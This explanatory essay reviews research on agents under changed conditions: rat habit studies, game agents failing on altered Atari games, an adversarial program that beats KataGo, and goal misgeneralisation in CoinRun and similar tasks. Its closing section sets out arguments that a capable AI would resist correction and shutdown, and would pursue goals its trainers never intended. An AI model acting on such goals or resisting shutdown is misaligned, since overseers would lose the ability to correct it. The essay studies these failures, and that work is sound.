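Extinction experiments can also confound the loss of reward with a change of surroundings, and Martindale separated the two in a thesis. Animals ran through a tube 72 millimetres wide to reach food, once a day for 15 days. Some then ran for another 25 days without food, one subgroup in the same tube and the others in a tube 10 millimetres narrower or wider. There was no sign of extinction unless the tube had changed as well. The result is probably specific to widely spaced trials in a simple apparatus like the tube, which had no places to go wrong. Tolman and Honzik's fourth group also ran once a day, but it got worse in an unchanged maze with 14 such places.

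### Food that has lost its value

An extinction test changes what follows the action. In an outcome devaluation test, the experimenter makes the food unattractive while the animal is away from the lever, then observes whether the animal still presses the lever.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported such a test in 1981. Rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then used injections to make some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. In the final test, pressing the lever produced nothing. Rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill equally often, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats must have connected the lever with a particular food and used what they had since learned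 about that food.

No food arrived during the final test, because a rat that pressed the lever and tasted the unpleasant pellet could have learned on the spot to press less. Any immediate difference between the groups therefore had to come from what the rats already knew.

Adams repeated the procedure in 1982 with different amounts of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once he had devalued the food, but devaluation made little difference to rats that had made 500, which kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it responds to the current value of its outcome, and a habit if it has stopped responding to that value.

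More practice does not always produce a habit. The result depends partly on the schedule of rewards, and rats that can choose between several actions with different outcomes can remain goal-directed through long training. The effect has been hard to reproduce in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to induce habits by overtraining had failed. Still, the rat experiments show that an animal can stop valuing an outcome without immediately giving up the action that produces it.

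### An artificial agent that forms habits

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent whose behaviour also becomes harder to change with practice. It has two recurrent neural networks that receive the same inputs. The control network, π, chooses the actions and learns from reward. The default network, π₀, learns to predict what the control network will do. Training seeks to maximise

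E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

where E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default network, L(π|π₀) measures how far the control network departs from the default, and λ weights these costs against reward. To keep the default simple, the researchers add noise to its weights, which limits how much information they can carry. The default therefore tends to absorb whatever the agent does most often, and the control network pays a price for doing anything else.

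In the lever task, the agent chooses between pressing a lever, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and "leisure", which always gives 0.1. Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents for 100 to 2,000 trials, then for 750 more in which pressing never gave a reward, and measured how likely each agent was to press at the end. Agents with a longer first phase were more likely to keep pressing. The effect was weaker in agents without the default network. Moskovitz and colleagues compare this to rats, in which shutting down part of a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum makes behaviour more sensitive to such changes in reward.

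The penalty for departing from the default explains the delay. It has the same mathematical form as the penalty that keeps a language model near its pretrained version, so for any fixed default the best policy again weights each action's default probability by exp(reward/0.1), where 0.1 is the penalty weight used in the lever task. Once pressing is no longer rewarded, leisure's reward is higher by 0.1, which multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. If the default gives both actions equal probability, the best policy presses 27 per cent of the time. If long training has made the default press 99 per cent of the time, the best policy still presses 97 per cent of the time. The habit gradually fades as the default learns from the control network and shifts towards leisure.

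A better alternative breaks the habit much sooner. In a second version of the task, once pressing was no longer rewarded, leisure brought an extra reward of 1 half of the time, which raised its average reward to 0.6. By the same calculation, this multiplies the odds of leisure by about 400, so even the agent with the 99 per cent default should press only about 20 per cent of the time. On this account, a behaviour outlasts its reward when the agent has practised it long enough to make it the default and has little to gain by doing something else.

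The same kind of penalty usually erodes an unrewarded skill in a language model, because it pulls the model back towards its state before the training. It protects the skill in the lever agent because it pulls the agent towards its own recent behaviour instead.

The default network can also keep using a skill to pursue the wrong goal. Moskovitz and colleagues trained an agent to walk to whichever of two places a cue indicated, one of which was the goal nine times in ten. After they disabled the control network, the agent still found its way through the rooms, but it went to the more frequent goal even when the cue indicated the other. They compare this behavior to reports of people with prefrontal damage who set out for a new destination and end up at a familiar one. Frequent reminders of the goal improved these people's navigation, which suggests that they could still find their way.

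Moskovitz and colleagues did not simulate devaluation, so their agent does not directly reproduce the result from Adams's rats. They argue, however, that habits are a side effect of a useful mechanism. In other experiments, agents with the same two-network design learned new navigation and movement tasks faster after practising related ones. The mechanism helps on average, but works badly when pressing a lever suddenly stops being worthwhile.

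### Paying people for what they already enjoy

Some psychologists have argued that paying people for an activity can leave them less willing to do it than if they had never been paid. In an experiment that Edward Deci published in 1971, students worked on puzzles in three sessions. In the second session only, half of them earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Deci watched what the students did during a break in each session, when they were free to read magazines or keep working on the puzzles. The paid students spent less of the break on puzzles in the third session than in the first, while the unpaid students did not.

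Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found something similar in 1973 among preschool children who liked drawing. Some were promised a certificate for drawing and received it. A week or two later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no certificate or an unexpected one.

Researchers still disagree about how general this effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not reduce interest overall, although tangible rewards do when people expect them simply for doing a task. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan analysed 128 experiments and found that expected tangible rewards reduced unpaid engagement, while praise increased it. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks, in which people had little interest to lose. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine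 Banko replied in 2001 with an analysis of 145 studies. They found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks, and that for interesting tasks the effect depended on what people had to do to earn the reward.

The evidence suggests that rewards can reduce interest under some conditions, but it doesn't support a general rule that they destroy motivation. These experiments measured how people chose to spend their time, and the children who drew less had not become any worse at drawing.

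### Animals keep learning, but deployed models usually do not

When a rat finds its food dish empty, it can see that the food is missing and act on that immediately, while its brain also keeps learning from the disappointment. In an artificial agent, engineers can separate these two effects.

The lever agent kept updating its weights throughout the 750 unrewarded trials. If the researchers had frozen its weights first, it would probably have kept pressing at about the same rate, whether it had trained for 100 trials or 2,000. It did receive its previous reward as an input, but half of its presses had gone unrewarded in training, so it was unlikely to have learned to stop when a reward was missing. The finding that longer training makes behaviour more persistent is therefore evidence about agents that continue to learn, unlike most deployed language models.

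The devaluation test is closer to a frozen model's situation. The rat learns that the food is bad before the test, and the experimenter then checks whether this changes an action the rat already knows. Developers can do something similar by telling a language model that its score no longer counts. However, the rat learned about the food by getting ill, which changed its brain, whereas the model only reads a sentence.

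## Game-playing agents in altered games

To find out what a game-playing agent has learned, researchers can freeze its weights and alter the game. The earliest large experiments of this kind mostly changed the level. In 2018 Farebrother, Machado and Bowling trained agents on the default setting of several Atari games and found that they did badly on the games' other built-in settings. Zhang and colleagues reported in the same year that agents with perfect scores in their training mazes could get very different scores from one another in new mazes.

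Agents that fail in this way have partly memorised their levels, and memorising gets harder as the number of levels grows. In 2019 Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 computer-generated levels of a platform game. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap narrowed with more training levels but did not close, even at 16,000. The same group later found a similar pattern in Procgen, a collection of 16 games with computer-generated levels.

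Training on more levels does not stop an agent from relying on a misleading cue that appears in all of them, such as the coin that always lay at the end of the level. Every match of the Atari game Pong contains a cue of this kind.

### Pong with a frozen paddle

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Its paddle is therefore usually close to the ball's height, and an agent can play very well by judging the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

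Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether agents had learned to do this. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so they altered the games by overwriting the console's memory during play. In Pong, they found the memory cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed. While its value was positive, meaning the ball was moving towards the agent, their program held the opponent's paddle still by repeatedly resetting it to its previous height. The paddle moved normally again once the agent hit the ball back.

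This change makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball, yet the score of an agent trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, fell from 18 to −15. The usual way of inspecting such a network is to map the parts of the screen that influence its choices. That would not have revealed the problem, because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a good player.

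The same frozen network played both versions, so it was still competent at ordinary Pong and would start winning again as soon as the opponent's paddle moved normally. But it had apparently never learned to return a ball without relying on the other paddle, and its training score could not show this.

### Drops across 17 games

Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari, their collection of altered games, to test six kinds of agent on 32 alterations of 17 games. Most of the alterations were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. Four of the methods (DQN, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN) learn the values of actions, as Q-learning does, but with a neural network instead of a table. IMPALA, like PPO, trains a policy together with a critic.

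| Game and alteration | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → −18 | 20 → −16 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: traffic stops | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 | 34 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 | −3 → −1 |
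| Kangaroo: no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | not tested | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 6,183 → 820 | 238 → 287 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and most of the agents could no longer get it across once the cars had stopped.

IMPALA is a partial exception. Its average over all the altered games stayed above that of professional game testers, though it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The average stayed high because IMPALA started so far ahead in some games. Even after its drop in Space Invaders, it scored about five times as much as the professionals. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting and correcting training data may have helped. But IMPALA also used a different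 network from most of the other agents, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

Agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture did better on some changes. In Boxing, a PPO agent given only the objects' positions scored 96 whatever the player's colour. The pixel agents' trouble with the red player was therefore probably a failure of perception rather than of boxing tactics. When the two boxers swapped starting positions, however, the object-based agent dropped to −65, while the pixel agent still scored 57. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees built on the properties of objects, had the smallest overall loss, at 20 per cent.

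### The comparison with people

The last column of the table is based on 128 people whom Blüml and colleagues recruited online, roughly eight or nine for each of 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while their scores were recorded, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars replaced two of the banks, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was changed.

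To compare players, the study uses the relative change in score after subtracting what random play would earn:

change = [(altered − random) − (original − random)] / |original − random|

where each random score comes from the same version of the game as the score next to it. Random play in Pong scores about −20.6. The people's average rose from −15.2 to −12.2, so they gained 55 per cent, while PPO lost 85 per cent. On the altered game itself, though, the two were almost equally bad. Freeway and Kangaroo make a stronger case, because there the beginners ended up well ahead of nearly all the agents despite having started far behind.

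The people also had some advantages. They always played the altered version last, after about half an hour of practice, and they could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights were frozen. Example instructions for Freeway also told players that the cars would be stopped. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of how well each adapts to a new version, since adapting is part of what people can do, but it is less informative about what the people had learned from the original game alone.

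### Whether an easier game is easier for a network

The human scores show that most of these changes make the games easier for people, but a network that receives pixels may have different difficulties. The PPO agents, for instance, received a greyscale picture shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so a colour change that would confuse no person could make two objects look alike. Blüml and colleagues say that people often do not notice the shifted shields in Space Invaders, but DQN lost about nine-tenths of its score.

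Small differences between alterations can also reverse the results. Another version of Freeway stopped all the cars in a different arrangement. PPO and M-DQN scored 39 and 40 points, better than in the original game, while IMPALA, which had coped with the first arrangement, fell to 11. Evidently each agent failed on particular images rather than on stationary cars in general.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained new agents on 13 Atari games and compared two kinds of change. On ten HackAtari alterations, a pixel-based PPO agent typically lost only 7 per cent of its performance. When the researchers shifted the picture by trimming some of its empty border, a change that would hardly matter to a person, the agent lost 88 per cent.

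The 7 per cent figure also suggests that the HackAtari results overstate how often such agents fail. For the comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues chose alterations on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to do well. The later study used mostly different alterations. Its average is small but includes some collapses, such as a drop from 3,907 to 466 in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Together, the two studies show that severe failures are easy to find, but not how often they occur under ordinary changes.

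Some alterations remove a source of points along with a danger. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her young and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. Without the monkeys, agents that had specialised in punching them had little left to do. Removing the submarines and sharks from Seaquest had a similar effect. PPO's score fell from 1,836 to zero, but people's average rose from 2,626 to 12,192, presumably because they could rescue divers undisturbed. Plenty of points were still available, but the agents had learned to earn them mainly in a way that no longer existed. These cases are therefore closer to the removal of a shortcut than to a simple change of scenery.

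The format of an agent's input can make it less likely to rely on a shortcut. Derstroff and colleagues hid the Pong opponent from agents that received a list of objects. Two agents with positions measured from a corner of the screen fell from 18 to −20 and from 18 to −19. With positions measured from the agent's own paddle, one agent stayed at 18 and another went from 13 to 14. This is probably because the second format directly gives the ball's height relative to the agent's paddle, so the agent has less need to use the opponent as a guide. The pixel agent also kept its score, but its result is not evidence about the shortcut, because the opponent was deleted only from the object list and still appeared on the screen.

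Members of the HackAtari team have since rebuilt many of the games from scratch, which makes them easier to alter. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on 15 of these games and again found that they performed worse on most alterations, including simplifications. They also acknowledge that some alterations change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, and recommend reporting changes of appearance, rules and reward separately. A further test would be to train a new network on each altered game. If it learned as quickly as on the original, the alteration would be no harder for a network, and the old agent's failure would have to come from what it had learned before.

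### Poker players that lose an action

The Atari agents' weights were fixed when they played the changed game, and nothing in the game learned to exploit them. In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) studied what happens when both players keep learning and one loses an action.

The main experiment uses Kuhn poker, played with a three-card deck. Two players each put in one chip and receive a card. The first player can bet another chip or pass, and if the second player answers a pass with a bet, the first can match it or fold. With perfect play on both sides, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, or about 0.056. A Q-learning program played both sides, and the first player's average settled at −0.041. After 10,000 hands, Kujur stopped the first player from putting in any more chips, so it could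 only pass, and then fold if the opponent bet. Its reward fell to −0.926 within an average of about four hands.

That number follows almost entirely from the rules. Against a player who always folds, the best reply is to bet every time, which wins one chip per hand. The program picked a random action 15 per cent of the time, and half of those actions were bets, so the second player failed to bet in 7.5 per cent of hands. In those hands the players compared cards, and the first player won as often as it lost. The first player's expected result was therefore −0.925 chips per hand.

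No poker knowledge could have improved this result, because the first player had no decisions left to make. Against an opponent that kept playing the best strategy for normal poker, the restricted player's average fell only to −0.228. The restriction alone therefore accounts for about 0.19 of the total fall of about 0.89, and the opponent's adaptation accounts for the other 0.70. When Kujur removed only the opening bet, so that the first player could still choose whether to match a bet or fold, that player's average stayed at −0.065.

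In a further five runs, Kujur allowed betting again after 5,000 hands without it. The average rose from −0.927 to −0.025, slightly better than before the restriction, and the recovery took no more than four hands. Four hands are too few to visit every situation in the game, so the program must have kept much of its skill even while its performance had collapsed. It could not try betting during the restriction, so the old values of betting stayed in the table.

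Both players continued to learn after the action returned, so this tests recovery less cleanly than freezing their values would have. The game is also tiny, and the recovery result applies to an agent that stores its values in a table. A neural network trained by DQN fell further under the restriction, to −0.994, and Kujur warns that deeper networks may not recover so easily. In a network, thousands of forced hands could change weights that the unused action also depends on.

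Losing an action does not always make an agent perform worse. Kujur removed the option to cooperate from one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, and found no collapse in performance. Betrayal was already the equilibrium strategy, so the restriction pushed the player towards it.

### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues made KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, lose heavily without removing any moves from the game. They trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo and rewarded it for winning, whether or not it learned to play Go well in general. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

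The most effective attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring while KataGo plays as if the ring were safe, and by the time KataGo responds, it is usually too late to save the stones. The same attack worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

An optimiser selected this distribution shift for the damage it does, whereas the Atari researchers chose their changes by hand. Most players will never steer KataGo into such a ring, so the 97 per cent figure measures how badly the program can fail against an opponent that has studied it, and is little guide to its results against anyone else. KataGo's weights did not change during the attack, so it remained superhuman against ordinary opponents, but it had a gap in its competence that millions of games against itself had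 not exposed.

Further training can teach a program to resist a known attack, but making it resist new ones has proved difficult. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the earlier attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

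## Agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

KataGo and most of the Freeway agents failed because they lacked a skill. An agent can also play an altered game well but score almost nothing because it is pursuing a goal that doesn't earn points. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in work released in 2021 and published in 2022.

### The coin at the end of the level

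Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiment in CoinRun, the platform game Cobbe and colleagues had used to study memorisation. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only thing that earns any. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, against a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

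An agent that cannot see coins will still run into one sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would miss the coin. The trained agent missed it less often, so it may have learned an attraction to coins that was too weak to change its course on most levels.

Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent go for the coin far more reliably, and randomising it in more levels helped further.

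Varying the goal's location during training helped less in a second game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner still went there when it was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around that corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer guaranteed finding the cheese.

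In the third game, the agent earns a reward only by opening chests, each of which takes one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it saw did well. In the test levels the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. The agent had learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent found them more often than it earned rewards.

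### What the critic had learned

PPO's policy learns from its critic's predictions, so one might expect the two to go wrong in the same way. Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's predictions for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

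The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just to the left of the wall, so an agent that shared the critic's goal should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right, although the reward was for the coin.

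An engineer who used the critic's predictions to infer the agent's goal would therefore have got it wrong. Repairing the critic might not fix the policy, since a policy can misgeneralise even if its critic has learned the true values.

### A guide that leads the wrong way

Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce this failure, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in an agent that other researchers had trained for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world, in an order that changed every time. It received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order led the way, then left at a random moment. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

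In the test, the partner visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it competently around the obstacles, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a policy that moves at random. Standing still would usually have earned 0 or 1. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down instead, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which did less harm.

This agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong. The recurrent network with two levers used such evidence because its training had included swaps. This agent's partner had always been right during training, so the agent had little chance to learn to stop following it after a penalty.

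In another example from Shah and colleagues, the only change between training and testing is the length of the game. An agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. They trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on games of 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields and so gathered fewer apples than it could have. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not make this mistake.

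### Two definitions and a hard case

Langosco and colleagues' criterion requires a low-scoring agent's path to look goal-directed. They tested it on paths they had constructed on a grid. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation needs a list of all the goals the agent might have, which is easy to write for a grid but quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

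Shah and colleagues also require that the agent was capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that it could learn to do the task well there more quickly than it could from scratch. This is close to savings. Their definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning, and neither definition requires a goal to be represented anywhere in the agent's network.

Suppose a coin sits on a high ledge that the agent can reach only with a kind of jump it never practised, and the agent runs underneath it to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues would agree only if the agent could quickly learn to reach the ledge with practice. Otherwise, they would say it lacks a skill. Shah and colleagues' distinction is more useful for anyone who has to repair the agent, although they call their account of capability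 provisional, and "quickly" has no agreed threshold.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that a wrong goal is often hard to tell apart from a missing skill. Hadshar's example is a system trained to recognise malignant tumours from images in which a ruler next to the tumour was a sign of malignancy. The system learned to look for rulers, and it fails on more varied images. Every answer it gives is consistent both with competently pursuing the goal of finding rulers and with never having learned to recognise a malignant tumour.

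The extra requirement helps here, at least in principle, because engineers could train the system briefly on images in which rulers carry no information. If it soon became accurate, it must already have had most of what it needed to judge tumours. If it took as long as a new network, it lacked that skill, however good it was at finding rulers. The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle pose the same problem. The coin agent is a clearer case of a wrong goal, because collecting a coin halfway through a level mostly requires running and jumping, and the agent was visibly still doing both.

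Hadshar also points out that all the known examples came from demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and test, and that researchers could observe only behaviour. The agent with the misleading guide slightly weakens the first objection because nobody designed it to fail, but it too ran in a research simulation. None of these experiments shows how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues say the same of their own examples, many of which they designed to demonstrate the failure.

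### How much variety is enough

The share of training levels that must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one varies between games. In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested smaller and larger shares in three maze games of their own. In two of them, an agent trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1 per cent was enough.

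They also prove that training can produce a corner-seeking agent when only a small share of levels place the cheese elsewhere. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds the perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, the corner-seeking agent is an acceptable result. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which agent training produces depends on what the network learns easily.

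They propose choosing training levels by regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so a program that searches for high regret will keep choosing those levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score in the new setting is guaranteed to be within ε of the best possible, for any mix of these levels.

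In practice, the result depends on how well the program can estimate regret. The most advanced version edited levels to make similar ones and was given the best possible score in each. It was robust in all three games at every tested share of informative levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. But those scores came from an algorithm that solves the mazes exactly, which designers of harder tasks will not have. When the program had to estimate the scores from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The agent had rarely done well in the informative levels, so the program had no evidence that a higher score was possible. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels and that the designers can generate them.

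### Goals that outlast their reward

An agent's goal may also come from a reward that its designers have since replaced. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then retrained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave them 108 agents with different histories. They tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it went to. Most of these objects were ones the agent had never been rewarded for reaching.

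The agents behaved consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a chess-style rating for each agent, and these ratings predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Features of the first object kept their value after the second stage of training, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the second object's new feature much less.

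A simple model reproduces all of this. Let φ mark which features the rewarded object has, let w hold the agent's value for each feature, and let an object's value be the sum of the values of its features. If all features are equally easy to learn, each stage of training changes the values by

w ← w + [(1/τ − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²] φ

where 1/τ is the object value at which training settles and ‖φ‖² is the number of features the object has. Take 1/τ = 4 and start from zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2, so training on red rings only has to add another 2, and it splits them between red and ring. The agent ends up with red at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1. Offered a black cross and a black ring, it would choose the cross 73 per cent of the time, although only rings earned a reward in its latest training.

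Rescorla and Wagner's equation partly inspired the formula, and in both, learning stops once the prediction is good enough, whichever feature is responsible. Nothing in the formula would lower the value of the cross, because crosses never appeared in the second stage. Withdrawing a reward in this way leaves the old goal in place, whereas in extinction the agent would keep encountering crosses and finding them worthless.

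The full version of Brown and Young's model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It has 57 fitted parameters, shared across 298 agents, some of them trained with distracting objects. It predicted the agents' choices better than a version based only on the last stage of training, but only slightly better than a version that left out the order of the stages.

Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour, though all had the same kind of network and each was trained only once. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Evidently a preference for one kind of feature does not carry over reliably from one set of mazes to another.

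### Editing the goal inside the network

If an agent can keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal, its network might store the two separately, and an engineer might be able to replace one without disturbing the other. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports an attempt to do this in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights. It earned rewards for a long list of achievements, many of which depended on earlier ones. For instance, it needed wood to make a crafting table and a table to make a pickaxe.

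The study first looked for the goal in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while choosing an action. Simple classifiers called linear probes could predict from these numbers which achievement the agent would complete next, or which item it would gather. But probes given only the agent's raw input did about as well, because the situation usually makes the next sensible step obvious. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found did not change the agent's goal.

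Changing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows or only for making torches, with a penalty that discouraged large changes to the weights. The author then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01 to 1 per cent) was enough to make it do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy. Transplanting the weights for two rewards at once usually produced an agent that pursued both.

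This suggests that a goal can change while nearly all of the network that carries the skills stays the same. Making torches takes wood, coal and a crafting table, and the original agent already knew how to get them. But the author rightly calls the results inconclusive, since most of the new rewards were for things the agent already did on its way to other achievements. The transplant may only have strengthened a reflex, such as attacking any cow in sight. The results give no evidence of a general slot for goals that could hold an arbitrary new one. A stricter test would choose a goal that plays no part in the original game and check whether the agent could plan how to reach it with its old skills.

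Some maze agents have been easier to steer through their activations. According to the Craftax study, Mini and colleagues redirected an agent in 2023 by editing its internal record of where the cheese was. In *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, adding the same constant to the activations sent an agent to a different object. These agents could see their targets, and it may be much easier to change which object a network heads for than what it plans for.

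### Whether capabilities generalise further than goals

Some AI safety researchers expect the coin agent's failure to become typical of very capable systems. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI's abilities will at some point start to work far outside its training, but its good behaviour will not carry over. Ramana Kumar's *Will capabilities generalise more* (2022) collects arguments for and against this view. The case for it has four main premises.

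1. Very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Soares compares these lessons to arithmetic, which is the same whether one is counting apples or anything else. Training on almost any sufficiently varied set of tasks should therefore lead towards the same general abilities.

2. The world corrects false beliefs. A robot that believes in a bridge that is not there will find out when it reaches the river.

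3. The world does not correct wrong goals. A robot that wants to leave parcels on lit porches can do so for years without meeting any evidence that this is a mistake. Soares calls the goal a "free parameter" of general intelligence, meaning that the same abilities would serve any goal equally well.

4. A capable agent has reasons to resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the agent off, so an agent that becomes better at reasoning will tend to find its way around a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

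Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and humans evolved hunger and sexual desire as proxies for reproductive success. When humans became clever enough to understand what evolution had selected for, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

Commenters on the essay questioned how much one can infer from this. One objected that any workable way to align an AI would exploit some difference between training and evolution, so pointing out the similarity settles little. Another noted that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas an AI can learn its model of the world and its estimate of reward separately and then plan with both. This commenter thought the difference would help goals generalise, though not nearly enough. Soares concedes that, inconveniently,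 he would not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view, and that he expects people who are sceptical now to remain so until it is too late.

The contrast between the second and third premises is weaker during training than it looks. Reward also corrects wrong goals whenever pursuing them earns less reward, as happened with the CoinRun agents when 2 per cent of the coins were moved. It can't do this once it is withdrawn, or if the right and wrong goals always earn the same amount. Similarly, the world corrects an agent's beliefs only while the agent is still learning. A Pong agent with frozen weights can lose every rally and learn nothing. The contrast is therefore strongest for an agent that keeps learning about the world after its designers have stopped scoring it.

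In a reply included in Kumar's post, Alex Turner argues that designers should ask which kinds of thinking their rewards strengthen, and worry less about finding a reward that would be safe to maximise. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* is less hopeful, arguing that training's preference for simple solutions helps an AI keep acting intelligently in new situations but does much less to keep it acting in line with human values.

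Beren Millidge argued the opposite in 2024, that goals should generalise further than capabilities. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Language models also learn a great deal about what people value from their training text, before they are trained with rewards. An AI in an unfamiliar situation might then predict quite well what people would want and lack only the ability to achieve it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI and how much it will do on its own.

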